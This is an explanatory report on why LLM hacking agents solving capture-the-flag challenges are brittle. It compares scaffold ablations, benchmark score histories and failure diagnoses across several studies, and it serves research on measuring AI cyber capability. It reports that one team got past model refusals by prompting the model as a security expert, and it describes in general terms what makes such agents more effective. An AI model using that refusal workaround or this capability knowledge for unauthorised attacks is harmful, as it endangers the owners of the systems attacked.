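# Why AI hacking agents are brittle: missing tools or weak generalization

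## Hacking agents, their brittleness and the two explanations

A hacking agent is a language model that runs commands on a computer to find or exploit a security flaw. It works in a loop, reading each command's output before choosing the next command. Firms want such agents for penetration testing, which means attacking their own systems to find flaws before attackers do. Governments and AI developers test the agents because attackers could use the same skill. The research is recent. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found 2 papers from 2023 and 37 from 2025.

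Many of the tests use capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are deliberately vulnerable programs or systems that each hide a secret string, the flag. Recovering the flag proves that the attack worked. Human teams compete in CTFs in categories like cryptography, web security, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does) and forensics (recovering hidden data from files or network traffic). The format suits machine testing because a simple program can check the answer. An agent's solve rate is the share of challenges, or of repeated runs, in which it recovered the flag.

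These agents fail at surprising points. One may break a cipher in a few commands, then stall on another challenge when a server prints a menu and waits for a reply. There are two competing explanations for this: the software around the model may lack something that a human at a terminal would have, or the model may be unable to apply its skill to challenges unlike those it met in training.

### Dynastic, from prompt to flag

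Dynastic is an easy cryptography challenge from a 2024 competition. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, made it one of the 40 tasks in their benchmark, and they put the fastest human solution at nine minutes after the competition opened. The solver receives a short Python program and a message that the program has encrypted. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, the paper on a challenge-altering tool called Evolve-CTF, print the relevant part of the code. It numbers the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, counts positions from 0 and moves each letter forward by its position:

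c = (p + i) mod 26

Here p is the original letter, i its position and c the encrypted letter; "mod 26" means the count wraps round from Z to A. The solver decrypts the message by subtracting the position, p = (c − i) mod 26. The program encrypts GO NOW as GP QSB, and subtraction recovers the original. The program changes only letters but counts every character, including spaces and punctuation, so a decoder that counts only letters turns GP QSB into GO OPX instead of GO NOW.

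An agent can complete this in four turns, the length of the shortest run that Zhang and colleagues logged. The opening prompt explains that commands can be issued to a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools, and specifies a format for the model's replies. The model replies with text that includes a command, such as one that prints the Python program. Ordinary software extracts the command, runs it and puts the output into the next prompt. On the second turn, the command might print the encrypted message. On the third, the model writes a few lines of Python that do the subtraction and print the decrypted message. On the fourth, it submits the flag, and a checking program compares the flag with the stored answer and records a 1 or a 0.

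Zhang and colleagues write the loop as three operations, here with words in place of their symbols:

- response, command = Act(memory)
- new state of the machine, output = Execute(old state, command)
- new memory = Update(memory, response, output)

The model takes part only in Act, where it turns one piece of text into another. Everything else is the scaffold (some papers say harness): the prompts, the tools, the memory, any division of work among sub-agents and the number of attempts. The model cannot run a program or open a file itself. If the scaffold cuts an output short before adding it to the memory, the missing part does not reach the model.

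Scaffolds differ a good deal. In Zhang and colleagues' default set-up, the memory holds the opening prompt and the last three turns, and a run ends after 15 turns. Each reply has five fields: a reflection on the last output, a plan, a thought about the next step, a log of earlier commands and the action. Honarvar and colleagues use a simpler scaffold from Inspect, an open-source framework for testing agents. The model alternates between reasoning and acting, with one tool for shell commands, one for Python and one for submitting flags. In each run, it may submit up to three flags and use up to 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text).

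The scaffold and the model are easy to distinguish in principle, but it is harder to tell which one caused a failure. Suppose an agent with the three-turn memory has not solved Dynastic by its fifth turn. The Python program it printed on the first turn has dropped out of the prompt. The model can carry on if it copied the shift rule into its plan. Otherwise, it will guess at the decryption or print the file again. Either a longer memory or better notes would have fixed the problem, so the failure can be blamed on the scaffold or on the model.

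### Where the challenges come from

Five names recur in this research:

- InterCode-CTF (2023) takes its tasks from picoCTF, a competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for high-school students.
- NYU CTF Bench (2024) has 200 university-level tasks from CSAW, a competition that students at New York University organise.
- Cybench (2024) draws on four professional-level competitions, with tasks that took the fastest human team anywhere from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.
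- Hack The Box is a company that hosts hacking challenges and competitions; 17 of the Cybench tasks, Dynastic among them, come from its 2024 contest.
- XBOW, a company that builds hacking agents, has published a set of web applications with planted flaws.

Most of this material is old competition challenges, many of which have published writeups explaining how to solve them. Zhang and colleagues scored competitions partly on whether they came with solutions and on how detailed the writeups were, because a task is hard to verify without a known solution. But a writeup on the public web can also end up in a model's training data, along with the challenge and its flag. Because of this problem, called contamination, Zhang and colleagues used only competitions from 2022 onwards. That cutoff helps only until the next generation of models, which will be trained on more recent data.

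An agent that worked out the shift in Dynastic and an agent that remembered the flag both receive a 1, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart. He and colleagues argue more broadly that pass-or-fail scores cannot separate real capability from a good fit to the benchmark.

### What brittleness looks like

In this report, brittleness means failure caused by a change that would not stop a competent human. Failing a challenge that defeats everybody does not count as brittleness.

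The standard example is the interactive session. The simplest scaffolds run one command, wait for it to finish and hand the output to the model. But a debugger, a program for pausing other programs and inspecting them, stops at a breakpoint and waits for an instruction. A server that prints a menu and a login on a remote machine also wait for input. A human would type the next line, but an agent can't if its scaffold closes the session after every command or hangs until a time limit expires. EnIGMA, a scaffold built for hacking, provides commands that add a breakpoint in a running debug session, open a connection to a server, and send it a single line. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) lists these commands but cautions that a model that has them is not guaranteed to use them regularly.

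That caution matters because the missing tool is rarely strictly necessary. Someone limited to one command at a time could still use a single command to run a short Python script that connects to the server, reads the menu and sends the reply. So when an agent fails at the menu, the scaffold lacked a convenient tool, but the model also missed a workaround.

Long output causes a different problem. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and scaffolds often set a tighter limit to save money. Zhang and colleagues allowed 6,000 tokens of input in their main runs. Even a modest program's machine code, printed in readable form, can be many times longer than that. A human can scroll and search through it, but the agent either receives only a fragment or receives all of it and loses its earlier findings. The agent can avoid this by searching the file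 for a keyword and printing only the nearby lines, but again the model has to come up with that approach itself.

The remaining case involves no awkward tool. Suppose we rename the functions and variables in Dynastic and insert a few loops that never run. This variant looks different, but it has the same weakness and the same route to the flag. The changes would slow a human programmer down by a few minutes. If an agent that solved the original fails on the variant, it is hard to say what tool it lacked, since it can still run Python and still has the message.

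### The two explanations, strong and weak

The strong form of the tooling explanation is that the model already has the skill needed for the failed challenges, and that a good enough scaffold would eliminate nearly all of the failures. The weak form is only that a better scaffold would eliminate a substantial share of them.

The strong form of the generalization explanation is that agents do not solve challenges unlike anything in the model's training data, so improving the scaffold helps only with familiar kinds of challenges. The weak form is that, other things being equal, the solve rate falls as challenges become less like the training data, though not necessarily to zero.

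The strong forms of the two explanations contradict each other, but the weak forms could easily both be true of the same agent. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the brittleness each explanation accounts for, which may differ between models and types of challenge. The strong forms are still worth stating because they make predictions that could prove false.

The two explanations imply opposite errors in judging how dangerous an agent is. If tools are the problem, a test with a crude scaffold understates what an attacker with a better one could do. Zhang and colleagues concede that their scaffold was far from the best possible. It had a short memory and few turns, and they did not explore specialised tools such as decompilers, which turn machine code back into something like source code. If generalization is the problem, a high score on old challenges overstates what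 the agent would do to an unfamiliar target. He and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate real-world capability.

| Change | If tools are missing | If generalization is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the scaffold, keep the model | The solve rate rises on familiar and new challenges alike, most of all where sessions are interactive or output is long | The solve rate rises on familiar challenges and hardly moves on new ones |
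| Replace the model, keep the scaffold | Different models stall at the same points, unless one of them can program its way round the gap | Results vary with what each model met in training and how far it can stretch it |
| Raise the budget | Little changes, unless the agent uses the extra turns to build a substitute for the missing tool | Little changes on new challenges; the agent spends the extra turns on the same unsuitable ideas |
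| Alter a challenge, keep its vulnerability | The solve rate holds, because the variant needs the same tools | The solve rate drops, and drops further as the variant looks less like the original |
| Set a new challenge | The solve rate matches that on old challenges of equal difficulty that need the same tools | The solve rate is lower even at equal difficulty |

Some of these rows separate the two explanations much better than others. A rise in the overall solve rate after an improvement to the scaffold fits both explanations, and only separate counts for familiar and new challenges can tell them apart. A gain from replacing the model is even harder to interpret. A newer model usually has more recent training data, which may cover challenges that were new to its predecessor, so the gain could come from greater skill or from a writeup. The last two rows give the clearest contrast, though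 each has a weakness. Inserted code makes a variant longer, which uses up tokens, so a drop in the solve rate may reflect the token budget. The other row requires challenges of equal difficulty, usually measured by the time of the fastest human team, but that time depends on which teams entered and how the organisers released the challenges.

### Failures that neither explanation covers

An agent can run out of turns while it is on the right track, and the run then counts as a failure, just like one that made no progress. Even if the turn limit is considered part of the scaffold, such failures are not clear evidence for the tooling explanation, because extra turns give the agent no new ability. The direct way to check for them is to raise the limit and measure the rescue rate, the share of failed challenges that the agent then solves.

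An agent may also fail because it lacks the necessary knowledge. The hardest Cybench task requires, among other things, a length-extension attack, a trick for extending a message and computing a valid checksum for the result without knowing the secret key. A model that has never seen the trick will probably fail with any set of tools. Most humans who had never seen it would fail too, so this failure is not brittleness, and further training might teach the model what it lacks. He and colleagues describe agents trained by reinforcement learning, with success on a challenge as the reward, and Cipher, a model trained on 300 Hack The Box writeups. If such a model improves, however, the question of generalization remains, because it may have learned a technique or may merely be familiar with more challenges.

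Some models refuse on ethical grounds to help with an attack, though this is a smaller problem. Zhang and colleagues saw such refusals in early trials and changed the prompt to tell the model that it was a security expert assessing a system.

Some tasks cannot be solved as given. CTFs often depend on several files and servers, and Zhang and colleagues found that many published challenges do not build or do not work. For every task in Cybench, they wrote a solution script, ran it automatically to confirm that it recovered the flag, and added a probe to check that each server was running. Not all older collections were checked this way. When Honarvar and colleagues selected tasks from InterCode-CTF, they had to drop some because of problems with the reference solutions, including a bug they reported to the maintainers. Defects can also raise a score if a faulty set-up lets an agent reach the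 flag without attacking the intended vulnerability.

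## Changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed

A direct way to test whether missing tools cause an agent's failures is to give it better tools, keep the model fixed and see whether the failures go away. Researchers usually run this test in reverse, as an ablation. They count the flags the complete agent captures on a set of challenges, then remove one component of the scaffold, such as the debugger commands, and run the agent on the same challenges again. They use the drop in flags to estimate what the component contributed.

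Comparing the published scores of two agents is quicker but much less informative, because the agents usually differ in several ways at once. He et al. see this problem among agents built for different kinds of attack, whose developers report gains on different benchmarks. An ablation has to keep the model, tasks, number of attempts and budget the same.

A comparison of scaffolds needs to use the same version of the model, because companies release updates under an unchanged name. Udeshi, Shao and colleagues (2025) reran an older agent for this reason in *D-CIPHER*, their paper on a scaffold of several cooperating agents, to see how much of any improvement came from model updates. The comparison also needs to use the same tasks. Researchers often drop broken tasks, which is legitimate but changes the percentage solved, since 40 solved tasks are 40% of a set of 100 and 47% of a set of 85.

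The effect of extra attempts is easy to underestimate. If an agent solves a challenge with probability p in one run, its chance of at least one success in k independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five attempts and 89% in ten. An agent with ten attempts can therefore look more than four times as good as the same agent with one. The budget of turns, tokens, money or minutes has a similar effect, and it can also hide the value of a component, since a tool that needs many turns will look useless under a tight turn limit.

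Smaller settings also affect results. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, studied the effects of maximum output length and of temperature and top-p, two settings that control how random a model's output is. When Udeshi and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.95, their agent's solve rate with GPT-4o on the 200 tasks of NYU CTF Bench fell from 10.5% to 9.0%, a difference of three tasks. An ablation with an effect no larger than this is weak evidence.

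Components can also substitute for each other. The agent may reinstall a Python package that the experimenter deleted, and the model may plan even without a planning step. So the losses from removing components one at a time need not add up to the gain from introducing them together.

### InterCode-CTF, from 40% to 95%

InterCode-CTF has the best-known score history in this field. In 2023, its creators reported that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks. Google DeepMind later reported 24 of 81 (29%) for Gemini 1.0, and EnIGMA, the scaffold with interactive tools, reached 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, then reported 81 of 85 (95%) without allowing any interactive tools.

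Some of the rise from 40% to 95% comes from Turtayev and colleagues excluding fifteen of the 100 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that no longer existed, two needed the ability to see images, and one had a flag that no longer matched its website. When they ran GPT-4 in a scaffold close to the original, it again solved 40 tasks, which was 47% of the remaining 85. If we count the excluded tasks as failures, the final agent solved 81 of 100. That still beats EnIGMA's 72, but by 9 points instead of 23.

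Newer models explain only part of the improvement. In the original scaffold, with one attempt per task, GPT-4o solved only 26 of the 85 tasks, far fewer than the older GPT-4, while the reasoning model o1-preview solved 49. The final agent used GPT-4o for nearly everything and o1-preview only to write a plan partway through. When GPT-4o wrote the plan instead, the agent still solved 79 tasks.

The original scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and cut each output to 500 characters. Turtayev and colleagues gave it the full history, raised the cut-off to 3,500 characters and installed the tools and Python packages it had tried to use. They also forced GPT-4o's replies into a fixed format and used ReAct prompting, in which the model writes down a thought before each command. With these changes, GPT-4o solved 71 tasks in a single attempt, up from 26. The 49 at the start of their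 progress chart is o1-preview's score. Allowing thirty turns instead of ten and adding a plan from o1-preview brought GPT-4o's count to 76, and allowing five attempts per task brought it to 81.

They then changed one thing at a time in the finished agent:

| Change to the finished agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Plan from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
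| No additional packages | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original method of reading commands, no fixed format | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 |

No single removal comes close to undoing the increase from 26 to 71, partly because the components overlap in function. The agent also gets five attempts, so it can become much less reliable and still find the flag at least once. This ablation therefore probably understates how much each component contributes in a single run.

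The change to the scaffold itself that reduced performance the most was to the format of the replies, which has nothing to do with hacking. A model that knows the right command but writes it in a form the software can't execute plainly fails for lack of tooling. Poor tooling clearly explains a large share of the failures with a scaffold as crude as the original one.

But we can't assume that conclusion holds for unfamiliar challenges, because the tasks are public and Turtayev and colleagues noticed that their agents occasionally submitted flags belonging to other tasks.

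### Keeping a session open

EnIGMA's interactive tools keep a debugger or a server connection open between turns. Turtayev and colleagues reached 95% on high-school tasks without such tools, so tasks at that level don't require them. Harder tasks might, especially in binary exploitation, where the attacker typically corrupts the memory of a running program and often needs both a debugger and a live connection.

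The category results on NYU CTF Bench partly fit that idea. Udeshi and colleagues calculated EnIGMA's category results from its published transcripts. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EnIGMA solved 18.0% of the binary-exploitation challenges, against 7.7% for the benchmark's own baseline agent, which has an ordinary command line. Across all categories, EnIGMA led by only 13.5% to 13.0%, because the baseline did better on reverse engineering and web challenges. On 50 Hack The Box challenges, the baseline solved 38% and EnIGMA solved 26%.

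This comparison is not an ablation, because EnIGMA also has a second model that summarises long outputs. Udeshi and colleagues also copied EnIGMA's overall scores from its paper but reran the baseline with up-to-date models. One configuration of D-CIPHER, which has no interactive tools, solved 28.2% of the same binary-exploitation challenges, which suggests that interactive tools help but aren't necessary.

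*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct experiment, using a scaffold called CTFAgent. Agents usually talk to a challenge server through netcat, a small program that passes text back and forth. In earlier scaffolds, the model saw the server's output only after the whole exchange had ended, so it couldn't try an input and react to the answer. CTFAgent adds three commands. The first opens a connection and returns the server's greeting, the second sends a single line and immediately returns the answer, and the third closes the connection.

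Ji and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo once on each challenge, with at most 30 rounds. The complete agent solved 73 of the 100 InterCode-CTF tasks and 18 of the 200 in NYU CTF Bench. Without the module that contains the interactive commands, it solved 61 and 8.

Losing more than half of the NYU solves is weaker support for the tooling explanation than it looks, because the module contains more than interactive commands. It also gives hints when the model misuses a tool, and it replaces Ghidra, a free decompiler, with a recent version of IDA Pro, a commercial one whose output is easier to read. Of the ten NYU challenges that the agent lost, three were in reverse engineering and three in forensics, where the work is mostly on files, and only one was in binary exploitation. On InterCode-CTF, Ji and colleagues counted the tasks where the agent at least identified the vulnerability, and found that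 removing the module cut them from 82 to 69. So large a fall is unlikely to come from losing live connections, and more plausibly comes from losing the better decompiler and the hints. The 12 and 10 lost solves therefore measure the effect of the whole module, and the interactive commands may account for a minority of them.

The interactive commands also have a drawback. Most of CTFAgent's failures on InterCode-CTF came from running out of rounds, and Ji and colleagues think line-by-line sessions are partly responsible because each round returns so little text. With a limit of 15 rounds, the same commands might have lowered the score.

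CTFAgent's other module searches a database of technical knowledge, which Ji and colleagues extracted from writeups of past competitions, and adds the closest matches to the prompt as hints. Removing it reduced the InterCode-CTF count from 73 to 59 and the NYU count from 18 to 13. The gain from this module supports both explanations. The module is part of the scaffold, but it also makes challenges more familiar, which is what a model needs according to the generalization explanation.

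Ji and colleagues also tested the agent on picoCTF 2024, a more recent competition of 46 challenges. CTFAgent solved 19, and the NYU baseline agent solved 12. The improved scaffold still clearly outperformed the baseline on newer challenges, as we would expect if missing tools explain the brittleness, though these challenges were again at high-school level.

### Dividing the work between agents

Udeshi and colleagues' scaffold, D-CIPHER, keeps the command line unchanged but splits the work among several copies of a model, each with different instructions and different information. An "auto-prompter" examines the challenge files for up to five rounds and writes a prompt tailored to the challenge. A planner receives that prompt and chooses steps one at a time, delegating each to a new executor that can run commands, write scripts and decompile programs. The scaffold shuts down each executor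 after it returns a short summary, and the planner then chooses the next step.

One of the forensics challenges consists of a text file of numbers that supposedly encode a QR code. The planner has one executor inspect the file and receives a brief description of its contents. It can then delegate turning the numbers into an image, and then extracting the flag. The raw numbers stay in the executor's memory, so long output doesn't fill the planner's memory, which holds only plans and summaries.

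With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a budget of $3 per challenge, D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of NYU CTF Bench, compared with 13.5% for EnIGMA and 13.0% for the rerun baseline. The baseline is the fairer comparison, because the copied EnIGMA score may come from an older version of the model. Udeshi and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the correct flag appeared anywhere in the agents' conversation, even if the planner never submitted it.

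The ablation gives mixed support to the design. Replacing the planner with a single executor working from the auto-prompter's prompt lowered Claude's score from 19.0% to 14.0%, a difference of ten challenges, so the division of labour seems to help. With GPT-4o, the same change lowered the score by 1.5 points, as much as the tiny change in temperature did. Removing the auto-prompter raised Claude's score from 19.0% to 22.0%. Nearly all of that gain came from binary exploitation, where the solve rate rose from 12.8% to 28.2%. On Cybench, removing it lowered Claude's score from 22.5% to 20.0%, a difference of one challenge. Udeshi and colleagues conclude that the auto-prompter helps in most cases, but these differences are too small and contradictory to establish that it helps.

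Changing the executor model inside the scaffold had a larger effect. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as executor, the solve rate fell from 19.0% to 13.0%, even though the stronger model still did the planning.

### Reach and consistency

A solve rate from one run per challenge depends on both an agent's reach, which is the set of challenges it can solve given enough attempts, and its consistency, which is how often it solves those challenges. If a scaffold change raises the success probability on each of ten challenges from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected number of solves rises from three to nine, even though the agent could already solve all ten given enough attempts.

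The clearest evidence on this distinction comes from *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs: A Second Look* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which revisits earlier claims that agents hack nearly as well as humans. The team chose 30 of XBOW's web challenges (10 easy, 16 medium and 4 hard), covering 14 classes of vulnerability. XBOW publishes no official solutions, so the team solved all 30 by hand.

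They then built three scaffolds, each extending the last. All three give the model the same two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python scripts, and have it summarise its notes when they grow too long. In the first, an executor does everything. The second adds an evaluator, another model instance that scores the reason for each action before the action runs. If the score is low, the executor must reconsider, up to three times per action. The evaluator's weakness is that it judges each action in isolation, so the third scaffold adds a planner, which explores the web application and writes a plan for both the executor and the evaluator.

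Each scaffold had three independent runs per challenge, with at most 50 steps per run. For comparison, Bouchari and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.5, but usage limits allowed only one run per challenge.

| Scaffold and model | Solved at least once, of 30 | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs, of 90 | Average steps | Average cost | Average minutes |
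|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor, GPT-4.1 | 9 | not reported | not reported | 36.7 | $1.43 | 2.7 |
| Executor, GPT-5 | 19 | 12 | 45 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 5.6 |
| Executor and evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 | 14 | 50 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 13.3 |
| Planner, executor and evaluator, GPT-5 | 19 | 16 | 53 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 15.4 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.5 | 19 (one run each) | – | – | 45.5 | $1.26 | 4.7 |

With GPT-5, adding roles kept the number of challenges solved at least once at 19, but raised the number solved every time from 12 to 14 to 16. The runs also took fewer steps and cost less, though they lasted almost three times as long. If Bouchari and colleagues had run each challenge only once, they would have expected about 15 solves from the simplest scaffold and between 17 and 18 from the most elaborate one, and they might naturally have reported that planning lets the agent solve more challenges. CTFAgent's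 single-run gains could also come from solving the same challenges more consistently.

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 in the simplest scaffold raised the number of challenges solved from 9 to 19. This suggests that the model matters far more than the arrangement of roles around it. As with any change of model, though, the gain doesn't by itself show whether missing tools or weak generalization better explains the brittleness.

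The four scores of 19 are not directly comparable, because Claude Code had a single run while the other agents had three runs to find each flag. With the same number of runs, Claude Code would probably have scored higher than the others, but it is impossible to say how much of that lead would be due to Opus 4.5. Three failures are also weak evidence that an agent can't solve a challenge, since an agent that succeeds in one run out of five will fail three times in a row about half the time. The three home-made scaffolds differ in planning and supervision but offer the same tools, and none has a browser, which some of the unsolved challenges require. The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that better organisation lets an agent solve challenges it otherwise couldn't, but it doesn't test whether better tools would.

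Results on InterCode-CTF suggest that changing the scaffold sometimes helps more than repeated attempts do. With the original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks, or 43 when given ten attempts per task. With the improved scaffold, it solved 71 in one attempt. More attempts with the original scaffold would be unlikely to close that gap, at least within any reasonable number. The Second Look study probably found a different result because its simplest agent started with more of what it needed. An agent that sees only 500 characters of each output lacks necessary information, but the simplest agent in Second Look already had a decent memory, a shell and Python, and could in principle do everything the extra roles did.

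### Scaffold comparisons from 2026

*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, by Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026), reports a larger spread. The researchers, most of whom work at the security company Alias Robotics, ran one of the company's models, alias2-mini, in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench tasks. Each scaffold had one run per task and the same time limit.

| Scaffold | Solved, of 33 | Total cost |
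|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | $5,122 |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 15 | $1,713 |
| Mistral Vibe, a small coding agent | 10 | $970 |
| GCAI, a minimal scaffold from Alias Robotics | 10 | $1,279 |
| CAI, a hacking scaffold from Alias Robotics | 7 | $727 |

So the choice of scaffold could double the number of solves with the model unchanged. However, much of CAI's shortfall may come from its budget. It stops after $10 or 100 turns, and it issued 386 commands in the whole experiment, against 8,370 for Claude Code. The two general coding agents ranked highest, contrary to the intuition that specialised tools do better. They solved 15 challenges each, 14 of them in common. GCAI did no better than Mistral Vibe, even though its developers had tuned it on Cybench by having a language model rewrite its code and keeping only the versions that scored higher.

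Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues instead argue that the best scaffold is a combination of dissimilar ones. Four of the scaffolds (all but Mistral Vibe) solved 17 challenges between them, two more than the best one alone. But running four scaffolds once each gives four attempts at every challenge. In an earlier test that allowed three attempts, alias2-mini solved 16 of the same 33, so repetition alone might explain most of the gain. Only three of the 17 challenges were solved by just one scaffold, and one of those three went unsolved when the team ran all four scaffolds again in parallel.

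In a final experiment, the four scaffolds could share notes in a common file, and together they found 19 flags, up from 17 in the parallel run. The paper credits the exchange of findings. But in its tally of which scaffold found each flag first, the entire net increase came from CAI, which went from two flags to four without ever reading or writing a note, so chance is a simpler explanation. All four scaffolds failed on the same 16 challenges when they worked separately, and the paper calls these the hard ceiling of the model.

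The team chose a mid-level model because a frontier model would solve most of the easier tasks in any scaffold, hiding the differences between scaffolds. They concede that stronger models might reduce those differences. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on a small reference scaffold for penetration testing, cites reports consistent with this. Some found that frontier models do competitively with a minimal scaffold, and others that extra layers of scaffold help smaller models attack networks of several machines.

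Research on coding agents has taken the same idea further. *Harness Engineering* (2026) proposes, as an untested hypothesis, that there is a minimum scaffold for a given model and task. The evidence includes a deliberately bare agent that fixes about 74% of the software bugs in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and an ablation of a system that rewrites its own scaffold. In the ablation, long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools added 3.3 and an intermediate software layer added 2.2, while the rewritten system prompt by itself lowered the score by 2.3 points. The improved scaffold also worked with models from four families. These numbers come from coding tasks and don't transfer to hacking, but as in the InterCode-CTF results, the changes that helped were to what the agent can see, keep or run.

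If stronger models need less scaffold, a growing share of their remaining failures should be ones that no tool can fix. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) reports two kinds of failure in tests of five systems on three benchmarks. Some failures came from missing tools or knowledge, which engineers can supply. Others persisted whatever tools the agent had, and the paper traces them to poor planning, poor tracking of what the agent had already found, and an inability to judge in real time how difficult a task is.

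## Reading failed runs to see what was missing

An ablation measures total flags across a set of challenges, so it can show that a component adds ten solves without showing why the agent failed on any particular challenge. To find out why, someone has to read the log of the failed run, which records each command, its output and usually the model's stated reasoning.

A cause inferred from a log is only a hypothesis. A run that ends when the money runs out looks like a budget failure, even if the agent spent the last hour repeating a useless command. Researchers can test the hypothesis by supplying whatever seems to have been missing and running the agent again.

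### From a log to a cause

The experimenter finds the last thing the agent got right, works out what it needed in order to continue, and supplies only that. The missing piece could be a tool, more budget or some understanding of the problem. Suppose an agent on Dynastic reads the shift rule correctly but counts only letters, so it submits a garbled flag. It has Python and plenty of turns left, so more tools or turns are unlikely to help. If the agent gets the flag after a one-line hint that the program also counts spaces, it lacked understanding.

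*CausalFlow* (2026) formalizes this test for agents of any kind. A failed run is a sequence of steps s₁, s₂, …, s_T that a checking program scores as 0. The experimenter replaces one step, s_t, with an alternative and lets the agent redo everything after it. If the score changes to 1, s_t counts as a cause of the failure. *DoVer* (2025) describes a similar procedure for multi-agent systems, which involves guessing the faulty step, editing it, replaying the run and comparing the outcome with the original. The repair should be as small as possible, because any run will succeed if the agent gets a big enough hint.

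The rerun also needs a control, since agents often succeed on a second try without help. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5 twice on all 104 of XBOW's web challenges. Codex solved 70 in each pass, but only 59 in both. Of the 34 it failed in the first pass, it solved 11 (32%) in the second with nothing changed. If the team had added a new tool between the passes, they might have credited the tool with all 11.

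*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* is one of the larger attempts to diagnose why these agents fail. Two researchers read 200 failed runs from five systems and attributed 42% of them to missing tools or knowledge. In these runs, the agent typically named the right attack but got the command wrong. They attributed the other 58% to planning and memory, where the agent had working tools but, for example, forgot a password it had found or stuck to one unpromising path. Missing tools or knowledge accounted for 68% of failures on XBOW's challenges, which usually take one to three steps, while planning and memory accounted for 79% on a simulated company network.

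The team then gave one of the systems, PentestGPT, the tool documentation it had lacked, and its solve rate on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%. They take this as confirmation of the diagnosis, but the rerun confirmed much less than the log readers had diagnosed. The 11-point gain is only 15% of the challenges that PentestGPT had failed, far below 68%. The two figures may be compatible, because an agent can lack things other than documentation and the 68% covers all five systems.

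The planning failures are also not by themselves evidence of weak generalization, because a better scaffold may fix them even when no hacking tool would. When the team added a scaffold component that estimates how hard each line of attack will be, the rate of planning failures fell from 58% to 27%.

### The eleven failures in the Second Look study

Bouchari and colleagues had solved all 30 of their challenges by hand, so they were well placed to diagnose failures. Their most elaborate scaffold, with a planner, an executor and an evaluator, solved 19. The planner named the right vulnerability in 23, but the agent failed to carry out the attack in 4 of those. Neither the planner nor Claude Code recognized the vulnerability in the other 7. The researchers conclude that recognizing the vulnerability is the main bottleneck and exploiting it is a lesser one.

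The step limit was probably not the main problem. Failed runs of this scaffold ended after about 40 steps on average, short of the limit of 50, because the agent could give up once it judged its plan to be wrong. The simplest scaffold hit the limit more often.

Bouchari and colleagues trace the failures to five classes of vulnerability:

| Class | Challenges | Their diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting: planting a script in a web page so that it runs in a visitor's browser | 3 | Recognized every time, but the agent had no browser |
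| Race condition: a flaw that appears only when actions arrive at nearly the same moment | 1 | The agent acted strictly one step at a time |
| Business logic: a mistake in an application's own rules, such as a shop accepting a negative quantity | 3 | Never recognized; the agent looked for standard technical flaws |
| Blind SQL injection: extracting data from a database that never displays it | 1 | The long exchange filled the context window |
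| Command injection: getting a server to run the attacker's command | 3 | The same |

These classes contain 11 challenges, which is also the number left unsolved, so the agent presumably failed all of them. If so, we can check the diagnoses against the planner's record. Three of the four execution failures were in cross-site scripting challenges, so only one of the other eight challenges failed in execution. The planner must therefore have missed the vulnerability in at least three of the four injection challenges. A full context window may well have made those runs worse, but it can't have been the first thing to go wrong.

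The race condition is a doubtful case of a missing tool. The scaffold took one action at a time, but the agent could have written a Python script that sent several requests at once. Claude Code could have launched parallel sub-agents but didn't recognise that it needed to. The agents' failure to think of sending simultaneous requests therefore mattered at least as much as any missing tool. The evidence is thin, since the XBOW collection contains just one race-condition challenge, according to *Mako* (2026), a paper on another web-hacking agent. *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) offers some support, as every model in its penetration tests failed at tasks that required reacting in real time.

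All the stronger systems in the Second Look study stopped at 19 solves and failed in the same classes. We should expect this when different models lack the same tool. If cross-site scripting requires a browser and none of the systems has one, they will all fail at it however well they reason. Bouchari and colleagues' own browser finding therefore undercuts their inference that the shared failures reflect "fundamental limitations in how LLMs reason about security". They did not run the obvious test, which was to add a browser and try again.

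Dhakal and colleagues' later results on the full XBOW collection cast doubt on both the claim of fundamental limits and the browser diagnosis. They ran unmodified Codex on Kali Linux, so it had the usual hacking tools but no security-specific planner, exploit modules or browser component, and they made two passes with each model. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Challenges | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
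|---|---|---|---|
| All 104 | 67.3% | 79.8% | 92.3% |
| Cross-site scripting (23) | 71.7% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| Command injection (11) | 68.2% | 86.4% | 100% |
| Business logic (7) | 78.6% | 71.4% | 85.7% |

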